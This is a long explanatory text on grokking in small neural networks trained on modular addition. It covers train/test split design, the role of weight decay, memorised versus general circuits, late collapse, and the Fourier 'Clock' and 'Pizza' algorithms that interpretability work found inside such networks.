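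Hu and colleagues conclude that transformers reason from similar cases, because a network that had learned the rule should do equally well whichever cells were missing. Their result shows that this way of training does not always produce the rule, even from a large training set. It is weaker evidence about the network that scored 100% on the random split, because that network was trained on different data. A training set with no gaps may lead to a general procedure even if one with a large gap does not. Hu and colleagues also removed cells in an experiment designed to produce grokking. Test accuracy rose late, as expected, but remained well below training accuracy.

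A theorem by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan uses a more intricate split. A pair (a, b) is in training if b − a is a non-zero square modulo p, meaning that it has the same remainder as some u². This holds out all pairs with certain differences, including every pair (a, a), but every number and every answer still appears equally often in training. The split suits the theorem, which concerns how accuracy can rise while the training loss stays flat. Its value as a test of inference would depend on the modulus.

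Swapping a and b turns the difference d into −d. Modulo 113, −1 is a square (15² = 225 = 2 × 113 − 1), so d and −d are either both squares or both non-squares, and a pair and its mirror fall on the same side of the split. Modulo 103, −1 is not a square, so for nonzero d exactly one of d and −d is a square. Every held-out pair except those of the form (a, a) therefore has its mirror in training, and the order rule (a + b = b + a) alone would score 102/104, or 98%.

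*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) applies the idea behind the mirror-free split more generally. It groups combinations of operations that produce the same output in at least 1% of cases, and one of its splits keeps each group entirely in training or entirely in the test. In an addition table, the natural larger group would be all the pairs with the same sum, which form a diagonal. But holding out the whole diagonal for 7 would not be a useful test. Since 7 would never be the right answer in training, every training step would push its logit down, and the network would fail on the diagonal whether or not it had learned to add.

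Holding out a number altogether fails for a similar reason. If 7 never appears as an input in training, no training error depends on its embedding. The embedding keeps its random starting values, apart from any shrinkage by weight decay, and nothing in it indicates that the symbol stands for 7. A person might work out by elimination that the one unfamiliar symbol must be the missing number, but training gives the network no way to encode that in the embedding. Hu and colleagues therefore require every symbol in the test set to appear in the training set.

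A fairer version would leave 7 in a single training pair, such as 7 + 1 = 8, and test the network on all other sums involving 7. Anyone who knows the rest of the table could identify the symbol from that one equation. This would resemble Evans's test, which introduces a new name in one sentence, and would be much harder than a random split, where each number appears in dozens of training pairs.

None of these splits prevents researchers from tuning their choices to the held-out examples. Power and colleagues divided each table into a training set and a validation set, with no separate test set, and tuned their training settings on modular addition and on rearrangements of five objects. Such tuning, like choosing the best checkpoint, does not weaken the evidence from a perfect score on the full table, but it may make a training method look faster or more reliable than it would be on a new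 task.

With a small table, it is easy to draw a fresh split instead of reserving a third set. In their main experiment, on addition modulo 31, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used held-out accuracy to choose the settings and the stretch of training to examine. They fixed both before drawing 20 new splits and 20 new sets of initial weights. The new runs measure how well these choices work on other splits of that table, but they don't show that the same choices would work for another modulus. The researchers had to choose the strength of weight decay again for one-hidden-layer networks at larger moduli.

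## Weight decay, training-set size and whether the rule lasts

Once a network has memorised its training pairs, its training accuracy can't improve, so it is not obvious why further training should lead it to a general rule. Weight decay is one possible reason. If weight decay does favour rules, then its use in training is some evidence about how a network will do on untested inputs.

### Why small weights might favour a rule

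Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this idea into a theory with testable predictions. They define a "circuit" as a part of a network's computation that turns inputs into logits. They suppose that a network can contain two circuits that fit the training pairs, one that memorises those pairs and one that works on the whole table. The network's logits are the sum of the two circuits' logits.

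Larger logits reduce the loss even after every training answer is right. If the right answer modulo 113 has a logit of m and the other 112 answers have logits of 0, the loss is ln(1 + 112e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.56 for m = 5 and 0.005 for m = 10. But larger logits need larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). When one circuit is more efficient than another, training can lower both the loss and the weights by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

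The general circuit already gives the right answer for any pair added to the training set, so its efficiency should not depend on the number of pairs. The memorising circuit has to store each new answer, so it should become less efficient as the set grows. Varma and colleagues therefore expect the general circuit to be more efficient than the memorising one only above a critical training-set size.

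Some numbers from their simulation make this concrete. They treat weight decay as a penalty of α/2 times the squared norm, with α = 0.005. A circuit whose norm is P at m = 1 has a norm of P × m^(1/1.2) at larger logits. At m = 10, the penalty is

0.0025 × 10^(2/1.2) × P² ≈ 0.116 P².

The simulation sets P to 1 for the general circuit and 2 for the memorising one, which gives penalties of 0.116 and 0.464. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that P² for the memorising circuit grows in proportion to the training set and reaches 4 at 4,000 pairs:

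| Training pairs | Penalty for memorising | Penalty for the general solution |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.058 | 0.116 |
| 1,000 | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| 2,000 | 0.232 | 0.116 |
| 4,000 | 0.464 | 0.116 |

Both circuits have a loss of 0.005 on the training pairs, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss. Doubling α doubles every penalty in the table but doesn't change the critical size, which is 1,000 pairs. With α = 0 there is no penalty, so this reason to prefer one circuit over the other disappears.

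To test the assumption about weight size, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on large parts of the real table. To produce the same logits, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, but the generalising networks did not. However, the weight size needed varied widely between random starts, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller weights than the generalising ones. The critical training-set size is therefore likely to differ from run to run.

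For generalisation to be delayed, the general circuit must be slower to learn as well as more efficient, or the network would generalise from the start. Song and Ye timed how long transformers took to generalise on modular division and to fit random labels with the same information content. Small transformers generalised faster than they could memorise and showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to store every training answer. A network can therefore learn a rule because the rule is quicker to learn than the individual answers, before the difference in efficiency matters.

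### Taking training data away

If the theory is right, a network that has the general solution should lose it when its training set shrinks enough. Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained each network on the full table until it was completely accurate, then continued training on a subset and measured accuracy on the remaining pairs. They tried seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten random starts for each.

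Training accuracy stayed at 100%. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, and with some intermediate subsets it settled in between. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. The sums in each subset were all correct and so consistent with what the network had learned, but there were too few of them for the general solution to need smaller weights than memorization.

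The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the subset size at which accuracy fell, as the theory predicts. Accuracy also fell on nine other tasks, and in most of them the subset size at which it fell did not depend on the strength of weight decay either.

These accuracies measure whether a general solution survives further training. They are not evidence that the network can infer pairs it hasn't seen, because the first stage included every pair. A network could pass an exhaustive check after the first stage and fail on most of the table after the second, so a claim of correctness applies only to the checkpoint tested.

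### Settling part-way

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might keep a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues looked for such mixtures in 200 networks trained from scratch, ten for each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. In at least six networks, held-out accuracy rose late and only partway, which the researchers call semi-grokking. In one example, it settled at 83%.

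Many other runs stayed at partial accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. One network, trained on 1,532 pairs (12% of the table), reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%. Copying answers from mirror pairs would have scored about 13%, so the network had partly generalised during the plateau. Six cases in 200 modestly support the theory, which allows such mixtures but does not require them.

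Other results suggest that the idea of a single critical size is too simple. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs ended near 70% accuracy, but networks that started with the general solution kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues themselves call the critical size oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

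The claim that the strength of weight decay doesn't matter also fits poorly with a result from Nanda and colleagues. Their transformers for addition modulo 53 never generalised at the usual weight decay of 1 but did at 5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the smaller table is easier to memorise, so stronger weight decay is needed to favour the general solution. Another possible explanation is that the runs at the usual strength ended too soon. Their main runs lasted 40,000 epochs, while Varma's slowest networks needed millions. If the modulus 53 runs were also that short, stronger weight decay may only have made the networks generalise before training ended.

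The critical size may also depend on the number of distinct sums rather than ordered pairs, as the mirror-free splits modulo 61 suggested. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on half of the table modulo 97. It grokked with a random split, which contains about 3,540 distinct sums. A mirror-free split of the same size contains only about 2,380, and with the same training settings, held-out accuracy stayed low in ten repeats.

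Tian and colleagues conclude that the training set has to contain enough information about the task, whatever its size. That is a sensible correction, but coverage can't be the only factor, because Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised from a 30% random split modulo 113, which also covers only about half of the distinct sums.

### Networks that generalise without weight decay

There is strong evidence that weight decay helps. When Power and colleagues trained networks to compose permutations of five objects, those trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data as those trained with most other changes to the training recipe. Pulling the weights towards their random starting values instead of towards zero worked nearly as well, so they concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit.

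It is less clear whether weight decay is necessary. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 did not grok without some form of regularisation (changes to training that discourage overfitting). When dropout replaced weight decay, disabling a fifth or a half of the neurons in one layer at random, all three networks generalised. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights did not work as a replacement. Yet Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the run that produced the best-known grokking curve, in which their network took close to a million steps to generalise on division.

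Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, offer an explanation based on rounding. Without weight decay, a network that already fits its training pairs can keep reducing the loss by scaling up all its logits. This leaves its answers unchanged but widens the margins between the logits of right and wrong answers. The usual softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves exactly 1. Since e⁻¹⁶ is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, wrong answers start to drop out of the total at a margin of about 16. Once they have all dropped out, the computed loss for that pair is exactly zero, and the pair no longer pushes up the logit of its right answer.

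Prieto and colleagues tested this on fully connected networks trained without regularisation on addition modulo 113. On training sets of intermediate size, held-out accuracy began to rise but stopped when these rounding errors set in. With 64-bit numbers, the errors came later and accuracy rose further. With 40% of the table in training, the errors came before held-out accuracy had improved at all.

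They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly: x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. For logits of 8 and −8, the exponentials differ by a factor of about 9 million, while the new function's values, 9 and 1/9, differ by a factor of only 81. With this change, the networks grokked at the same 40% without regularisation, while their weight norm rose substantially. Generalisation therefore does not require a falling norm. In another experiment, removing the part of each update that only scales up the logits eliminated most of the delay.

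The sweep in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* seems at first to support the opposite view. Its authors trained three transformers at each of six strengths of weight decay on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, for up to 400,000 steps:

| Weight decay | Runs reaching 99% held-out accuracy | Mean delay after fitting the training set (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – |
| 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 203,000 |
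| 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,000 |
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,000 |
| 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

Fully connected networks with a different update rule needed far weaker weight decay. The delay before they generalised grew from 25,000 steps at a strength of 0.001 to 220,000 at 0.0001. At 0.00005, only one of three networks generalised, after a delay of 388,000 steps. At 0.002, none could fit the training set. The study concludes that grokking occurs only in a narrow range of strengths, and that too little weight decay prevents generalisation.

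The upper limit on weight decay looks real for those networks, but the lower limit may only reflect when training stopped. The delay lengthens as weight decay weakens, and the last success came fewer than 12,000 steps before the budget ran out. The study did not try zero weight decay or extend the failed runs. It found a typical weight norm at the moment of grokking in networks that all used weight decay, so that finding doesn't conflict with the rising norms Prieto and colleagues saw.

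These results are consistent if weight decay is one of several ways to keep a network moving towards a general solution. It penalises memorising when there is enough data, and it keeps logits from growing until rounding errors stop training. More training data, higher precision or a different loss function can have some of the same effects. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete because grokking can occur without weight decay, and suggest that ordinary training has a similar but weaker built-in bias. On this reading, a finding that weight decay is necessary holds only for a given amount of data, number format and training time.

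### Memorised mistakes alongside the rule

A network can generalise while keeping its memorised answers. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on modular addition after replacing some training labels with random ones. In one set of runs, they trained on half the addition table and corrupted 35% of the training labels. Without regularisation, the network reproduced nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and also answered nearly all the held-out pairs correctly.

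The network has then memorised wrong labels for about 17% of the full table, so it is right on only about 83% of all pairs despite its near-perfect held-out score. These networks trained on squared error, which gives every logit a target value. Scaling the logits past their targets increases this error, which may be why the networks could generalise without weight decay.

With suitable weight decay, the network still answered the held-out pairs correctly but stopped reproducing the wrong labels. It first fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and only later gave the true sums for the corrupted pairs. Its training accuracy, scored against the labels it had trained on, therefore dropped and settled near 65%. Here weight decay made the network correct on far more of the full table, although the held-out score hardly changed.

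Doshi and colleagues also found that different neurons handled memorisation and generalisation. They ranked neurons by how regularly their weights repeated across the numbers, a pattern typical of networks that generalise on this task. Removing the least regular neurons first lowered accuracy on the corrupted pairs but left held-out accuracy high. Removing the most regular first did the reverse. Weight decay and dropout turned memorising neurons into generalising ones, while batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their influence.

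With clean labels, the stored answers would agree with the rule, so no accuracy measurement could reveal them. Weight decay makes such storage less likely to survive, but confirming that it is gone requires a mechanism check.

### Losing the rule late in training

Held-out accuracy can also fall when the training data stay the same. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a fully connected network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around 1 million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. With weight decay, test accuracy dipped slightly after its peak and then levelled off.

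Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, report the same pattern in a transformer trained on modular addition for much longer than usual: its test accuracy fell back to chance, again with perfect training accuracy. They say the digit network fell to chance too, but it still scored above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, so it had kept part of what it learned.

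They propose a warning sign that needs no test data. They shuffle the entries of a layer's weight matrix, which should destroy any pattern, and compare the eigenvalues of the resulting correlation matrix with the range that random matrix theory predicts. Eigenvalues far outside this range became common as accuracy collapsed. In the digit network, weight decay reduced both these outliers and the fall in accuracy. This sign would be most useful for tasks with too many inputs to test, but the evidence so far comes from two small experiments.

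Too much weight decay can make a network fail late in training, as can too little. With very strong weight decay, some of the networks that Doshi and colleagues trained generalised and then lost their accuracy on both training and held-out pairs, because their weights had shrunk almost to zero. This happened only with certain activation functions and update rules.

### What weight decay adds to a test score

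When a computer can test every entry in a table, that test shows whether the network is correct on the table, and weight decay adds no further evidence. Weight decay also does not guarantee a correct network. The baseline network in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* trained with weight decay for 400,000 steps and levelled off at 99.35% held-out accuracy, or about 49 wrong answers.

Weight decay matters as evidence when some inputs remain untested. Suppose two networks pass the same random sample of questions from a very large table, but only one was trained with weight decay and on plenty of data. We have more reason to expect that network to be right on the rest, because its training penalised storing answers one by one. How much more reason depends on how similar networks have performed. In the transformer sweep, all 15 runs with weight decay of 0.1 or more reached 99% held-out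 accuracy. If we treat them as one group, the 95% upper bound on the rate of failing to reach that threshold is still 18%, and each run could have had up to 75 wrong answers when it crossed it.

The expectation also depends on which rules fit the training set. Weight decay favours a solution that fits the training data with small weights, which need not be the intended rule. If a network were trained on addition modulo 113 using only pairs whose ordinary sum was below 113, ordinary addition would fit the data as well as modular addition, and weight decay would favour whichever needed smaller weights. Only testing the network on pairs with larger sums, or examining its internals, could show which of the two it had learned.

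## Opening the modular addition network: what the mechanism check found

The main transformer for addition modulo 113 has a held-out loss so small that it must answer every held-out sum correctly. Nanda and colleagues examined its weights and activations to find out how. They concluded that the network turns each number into angles, adds the angles, and scores every possible answer by how closely it matches the total.

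### Adding numbers by adding angles

The method is easiest to see modulo 5, with the numbers 0 to 4 placed around a circle, 72° apart. The number 3 is then at 216° and 4 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. Because a full turn leads back to the same point, the method needs no separate step to subtract 5.

A network that works this way represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of the point on the circle. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

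cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The angle 216° has cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588, and 288° has cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. So

cos(x + y) = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

sin(x + y) = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

These are the coordinates of 144°. The last step compares this total with each possible answer. If z is the angle of the answer c, its score is

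cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) · cos z + sin(x + y) · sin z.

The score is 1 if the angles match and lower if they don't. The answers 0 to 4 score −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network outputs 2.

At frequency k, the number n sits at angle wn on the circle, where w = 2πk/113 for addition modulo 113, so counting from 0 to 113 takes k full turns. The main network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For inputs a and b, its logit for an answer c is roughly a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over these five frequencies.

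The identities require the network to multiply, but a layer of weights can only scale its inputs and add them. Attention, the step in which a transformer moves information between positions in its input, is one source of products because it multiplies the values it moves by factors that also depend on the input. The network has four attention heads, which are parallel copies of this step, and the outputs of two of them contain products of waves.

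Neurons can also supply products. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network in which each neuron receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. If the neuron squares that sum, the result includes twice the product of the two waves, because (p + q)² = p² + 2pq + q². Pearce and colleagues prove that five such neurons can add exactly. Ordinary neurons, which replace negative inputs with zero, approximate this well enough that five of them reached perfect accuracy modulo 67 when the numbers started out on a circle.

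The algorithm also explains how a network can answer sums it has never seen. Each number has one set of angles, which the network uses in every sum containing that number. The training sums that involve 7 determine the angles for 7, and the network uses those same angles to answer the held-out sums that involve 7. A lookup table stores each answer separately, so the entries for the training sums don't determine the held-out answers.

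### Why several frequencies

One frequency would be enough for perfect accuracy, because the right answer always scores 1 and every other answer scores less. But the margin would be small, because at any frequency some wrong answer is only 1/113 of a turn from the right one and scores cos(3.19°) = 0.9985. At frequency 14, that wrong answer is 8 places from the right one, since 8 × 14 = 112, one short of 113.

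Other frequencies put that rival elsewhere on the circle. Take 60 + 70, which is 17 modulo 113:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

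The answer 25 scores almost as high as 17 at frequency 14 but is on the opposite side of the circle at frequency 35. The highest-scoring wrong answers overall are 33 and 1, which are equally far from 17 in opposite directions and each score 2.41 less. The trained network weights the frequencies unequally, with the largest weight about 1.6 times the smallest, but the highest-scoring wrong answer still gets only about half the right answer's score.

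Wider margins matter because training rewards confident answers and weight decay penalises large weights. To reach a margin of 10, a network with a single frequency would have to multiply its wave by about 6,500. With these five frequencies, multiplying each wave by about 4 is enough. Pearce and colleagues give the same explanation for their own network, which adds modulo 67 with 24 neurons and learned frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26.

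### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence, starting with periodic structure in the network. The embedding represents each number from 0 to 112 with 128 values. Taking the value at one position for every number gives a list of 113 values, which a Fourier transform splits into waves of 56 frequencies. All 56 would have similar strength in a random embedding, but only six were appreciably strong in the trained network, and the later layers made significant use of five. The attention weights, neuron activations and logits were also periodic.

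Periodic embeddings are weak evidence on their own, because a network can have them without using them to generalise. Pearce and colleagues found a small network, trained without weight decay, that started to generalise and then switched to memorising while its embeddings were periodic.

Nanda and colleagues next examined the matrix that turns neuron activations into logits. It consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Each pattern draws on one combination of neurons, and a single wave in a + b explains between 93% and 98% of the variance in each combination. They then fitted the logits with a sum of five cosines. This formula has only five adjustable numbers, one for each frequency, but explains 95% of the variance in all 113³ (about 1.44 million) logits.

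Individual neurons also fit this account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of waves at a single frequency and their products explains more than 85% of the variance. These neurons fall into groups by frequency. The 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group, for example, affect the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency.

These fits show that the network's activations resemble those of the algorithm. Ablation tests whether its answers depend on the resemblance:

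| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten patterns between neurons and logits | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove all but the key frequencies from the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons | 0.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with the five-cosine formula | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten patterns and keep everything else | 5.27 |

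The last row is the strongest result. Without the ten patterns, the network does worse than if it gave all 113 answers the same probability, which would produce a loss of ln 113 ≈ 4.73. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss markedly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

The improvements are easy to overrate. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduces the loss by 70%, but the loss was already tiny. The reduction is equivalent to adding about 1.2 to margins that are typically 15 or more, and accuracy does not change. Removing the skip connection, a direct path around the neurons, has an effect of similar size in the other direction, nearly quadrupling the loss. Nanda and colleagues disregard that increase because the loss is still so small and accuracy does not change. The improvements do show that the rest of the logits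 was not contributing to the right answers.

Four more networks trained from different random starts showed the same pattern. Each had its own three or four key frequencies. Removing them raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it to about 0.6 × 10⁻⁷.

The fit was looser in some networks trained differently. In one, trained on 80% of the table, cosines at two key frequencies explained only 64% of the variance in the logits. In three trained with dropout, they explained 71% to 74%, and the embeddings were not concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network that generalised with weight decay uses some version of the algorithm. But later work found that some networks for this task use a different algorithm called Pizza.

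### The mechanism forms before the score rises

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they defined two measures to find out from earlier checkpoints when the network had started to use them. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits. It falls as the general mechanism becomes able to produce correct answers by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing the key ones should barely raise the loss if the network memorises, but raise it a lot if the network uses the algorithm.

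The two measures, together with the weights, divide the main training run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls | – |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises | falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off | drops sharply |

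For about 8,000 epochs, the network was building the mechanism it would eventually use to compute every sum, but a held-out test would have revealed little of this. Held-out accuracy rose only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removed most of the memorised part.

Accuracy can lag behind gradual changes in the network and then jump, because it depends only on whether the right answer outscores its rivals. Suppose that on one held-out pair, the key frequencies put the right answer 4 ahead of a rival, while the memorised part puts the rival 6 ahead. The rival leads by 2 overall, so the network's answer is wrong. If the first lead grows to 5 and the second shrinks to 4, the right answer leads by 1 and the network's answer is correct.

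All five networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise and the network did not generalise, so a rise in excluded loss is not just an effect of longer training. Networks trained on 60% or more of the table generalised at once, with no lag after memorising, and they too ended up with the Fourier algorithm.

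Restricted loss on held-out pairs can reflect what a network stored about training pairs. To split the logits into waves, a researcher has to run the network on the whole addition table. Discarding most of the waves then blends the logits of different pairs, including training pairs. For example, a lookup table could give the right answer a logit of 20 on every training pair and set all other logits to zero. After the restriction, the right answer would lead by about a quarter of a logit on nearly every held-out pair, even though the lookup table stores nothing about those pairs.

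High *accuracy* after the restriction, which Nanda and colleagues also plot, is therefore poor evidence of a general mechanism. The loss after the restriction is better evidence, because for the lookup table it would be about 4.2, not much below the 4.73 of a uniform guess. Excluded loss is better still, because taking out the key frequencies would remove only about half a logit of the lookup table's 20 on its training pairs.

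Both measures also depend on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nobody watching the main run at epoch 5,000 would have known to track frequency 14. As a partial remedy, Nanda and colleagues suggest computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. This doesn't require knowing the final frequencies, but it still assumes that the network will learn an algorithm based on waves. They also have no way to predict when accuracy will jump.

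### Refitting the last layer

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found a similar lag with a test that requires no assumptions about waves. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 80% of the addition table modulo 31. At regular checkpoints, they fitted new output weights to the unchanged hidden activations using ridge regression, a least-squares fit that penalises large weights. They used only the training pairs for the fit and never put the new weights into the network.

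In all 20 runs, the refitted output reached 90% held-out accuracy at update 6,500. The networks' own outputs reached that level between updates 9,631 and 11,665. So for at least 3,000 updates, the hidden layer was good enough to answer unseen sums accurately with output weights refitted on the training pairs alone, but the network's own output weights were not yet that accurate. The training loss varied by less than 8% from update 4,500 to 12,000, so it barely reflected the change.

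The 90% accuracy on held-out pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because most of those pairs have a mirror in the training set. With 80% of the table used for training, a network could score 90% while getting only about half of the held-out pairs without a mirror right.

The result also depends on the architecture. In one-block transformers modulo 113, the same refit reached 50% accuracy later than the network in all ten runs, by a median of 1,200 updates. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan attribute this to the refit giving equal weight to all 56 frequencies, although the transformer's activations carried only 7 to 13 of them. When they limited the refit to the eight strongest frequencies on the training pairs, it led the network in all ten runs, by a median of 700 updates.

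A successful refit shows only that someone could read the information from the activations, not that the network's own output was using it. But limiting the network's own logits to those eight frequencies, with no refitting, gave about the same lead. In the transformer, the delay therefore seems to come from memorised terms that mask a working mechanism, much as Nanda and colleagues described. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose the eight frequencies from the training data at the time, which also answers part of the objection about hindsight.

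### The same identities in an image generator

In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) report a similar mechanism in a very different kind of model, a diffusion model, which generates an image by turning random noise into a picture step by step. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. Given pictures of two letters, the model had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. They trained it on 90% of the pairs, using a mirror-free split.

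When each letter always had the same picture, the model first memorised its training pairs and much later reached near-perfect accuracy on the pairs it hadn't trained on. Four frequencies dominated its internal activations. In the combinations that Kim and colleagues examined, products of waves with the signs required by the trigonometric identities explained 87% to 96% of the variance at these four frequencies and 1% or less at every other frequency.

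The evidence is less direct than for the transformer. A model that draws pictures has no logits, so Kim and colleagues had to estimate which combinations of activations to examine. They did this by recording the activations with the correct picture already in the answer slot. Their evidence for the identities also comes from these fits and doesn't include frequency ablations, which provide the strongest evidence for the transformer.

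The next version of the task used 256 pictures of each letter. Widening the standard model didn't make it generalise on this version, but adding a layer of neurons before the attention step did. There are about 35 million possible pairs of input pictures, and each takes 50 drawing steps, so checking them all would take a lot of computation. The model got about 95% of 5,819 sampled sums right. Those sums cover all 529 pairs of numbers, including training pairs, so the score doesn't measure held-out accuracy alone. A separate image classifier marked the drawings, so an error could come from the arithmetic, the drawing or the marking.

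The mechanism check shows when the model does the arithmetic. Kim and colleagues inserted a noisy picture of a wrong letter part-way through the process. The model could replace it with the right letter when the insertion came early, but never did when it came at step 20 of 50 or later. The concentration on a few frequencies also broke down most sharply at around step 20. Across several moduli and two sets of characters, the timing of this breakdown accounted for 84% of the variation in when correction failed. Kim and colleagues infer that the model computes the sum first and spends the remaining steps refining the picture. The insertion test alone would not establish this, because later insertions contain less noise and so show the wrong letter more clearly, but the internal measurements also support the inference.

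### From a description to a guarantee

For addition modulo 113, the mechanism check could not have replaced the exhaustive check. Splitting the logits into waves already required running the network on all 12,769 pairs, and checking those answers would have been quicker than analysing the logits.

The mechanism check supports the claim that the network learned an algorithm, because a stored list has no small set of frequencies whose removal ruins all its answers. The account also predicts results that the ablations didn't test. For instance, adding the angles for 3 to those in the embedding of 7 should make the network treat 7 as 10 in every sum.

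The description is approximate. No single-frequency formula fits the remaining 79 neurons to the same standard, and 5% of the variance in the logits is unexplained. Variance explained is also an average over all the logits, so it is weak evidence that any particular answer is right. The network with 64% of its variance explained made no errors on its held-out pairs, while the five two-layer transformers that averaged 99.6% accuracy had between 84% and 92% explained. To guarantee that the answers are right, researchers would need to prove that the unexplained part of the logits never outweighs the correct answer's margin. They have derived guarantees of this general kind from the mechanism of a network for another small task.

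Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took significant manual effort and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this one task. The pattern was also easier to find because waves are a natural way to describe addition on a circle, so they could use a standard tool.

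## Clock and Pizza: two algorithms for the same addition table

The transformer that adds modulo 113 does so by adding angles, but another network can fill in an addition table just as well while computing the answers differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with two one-layer transformers for addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, the researchers fixed every attention weight at 1, so the attention step could only add the embeddings of the two numbers. They trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs, with weight decay, and kept only runs that got all the remaining pairs right.

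Both networks placed the numbers around circles. The network with ordinary attention used that attention to multiply cosines and sines, and so add the angles. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. The network with fixed attention could not multiply this way and used another method, which they call Pizza.

### Finding a sum from a midpoint

Pizza works with the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour dial with a radius of 1, the pairs that add up to 4 have these midpoints:

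| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 2 o'clock | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 2 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 12 + 4 | 2 o'clock | 0.5 |
| 11 + 5 | none | 0 |
| 10 + 6 | 8 o'clock | 0.5 |
| 9 + 7 | 8 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 8 + 8 | 8 o'clock | 1 |

All seven midpoints lie on the line from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock. Each of the other sums has its own line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. The regions closest to each line look like pizza slices.

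The network still has to treat the two ends of a line alike. Doubling the angle does this: 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock become 4 and 16, which are both 4 o'clock. Neurons that replace negative inputs with zero can approximate the doubling, because they can compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. In one network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, 44 neurons together closely approximated a wave with this doubled frequency.

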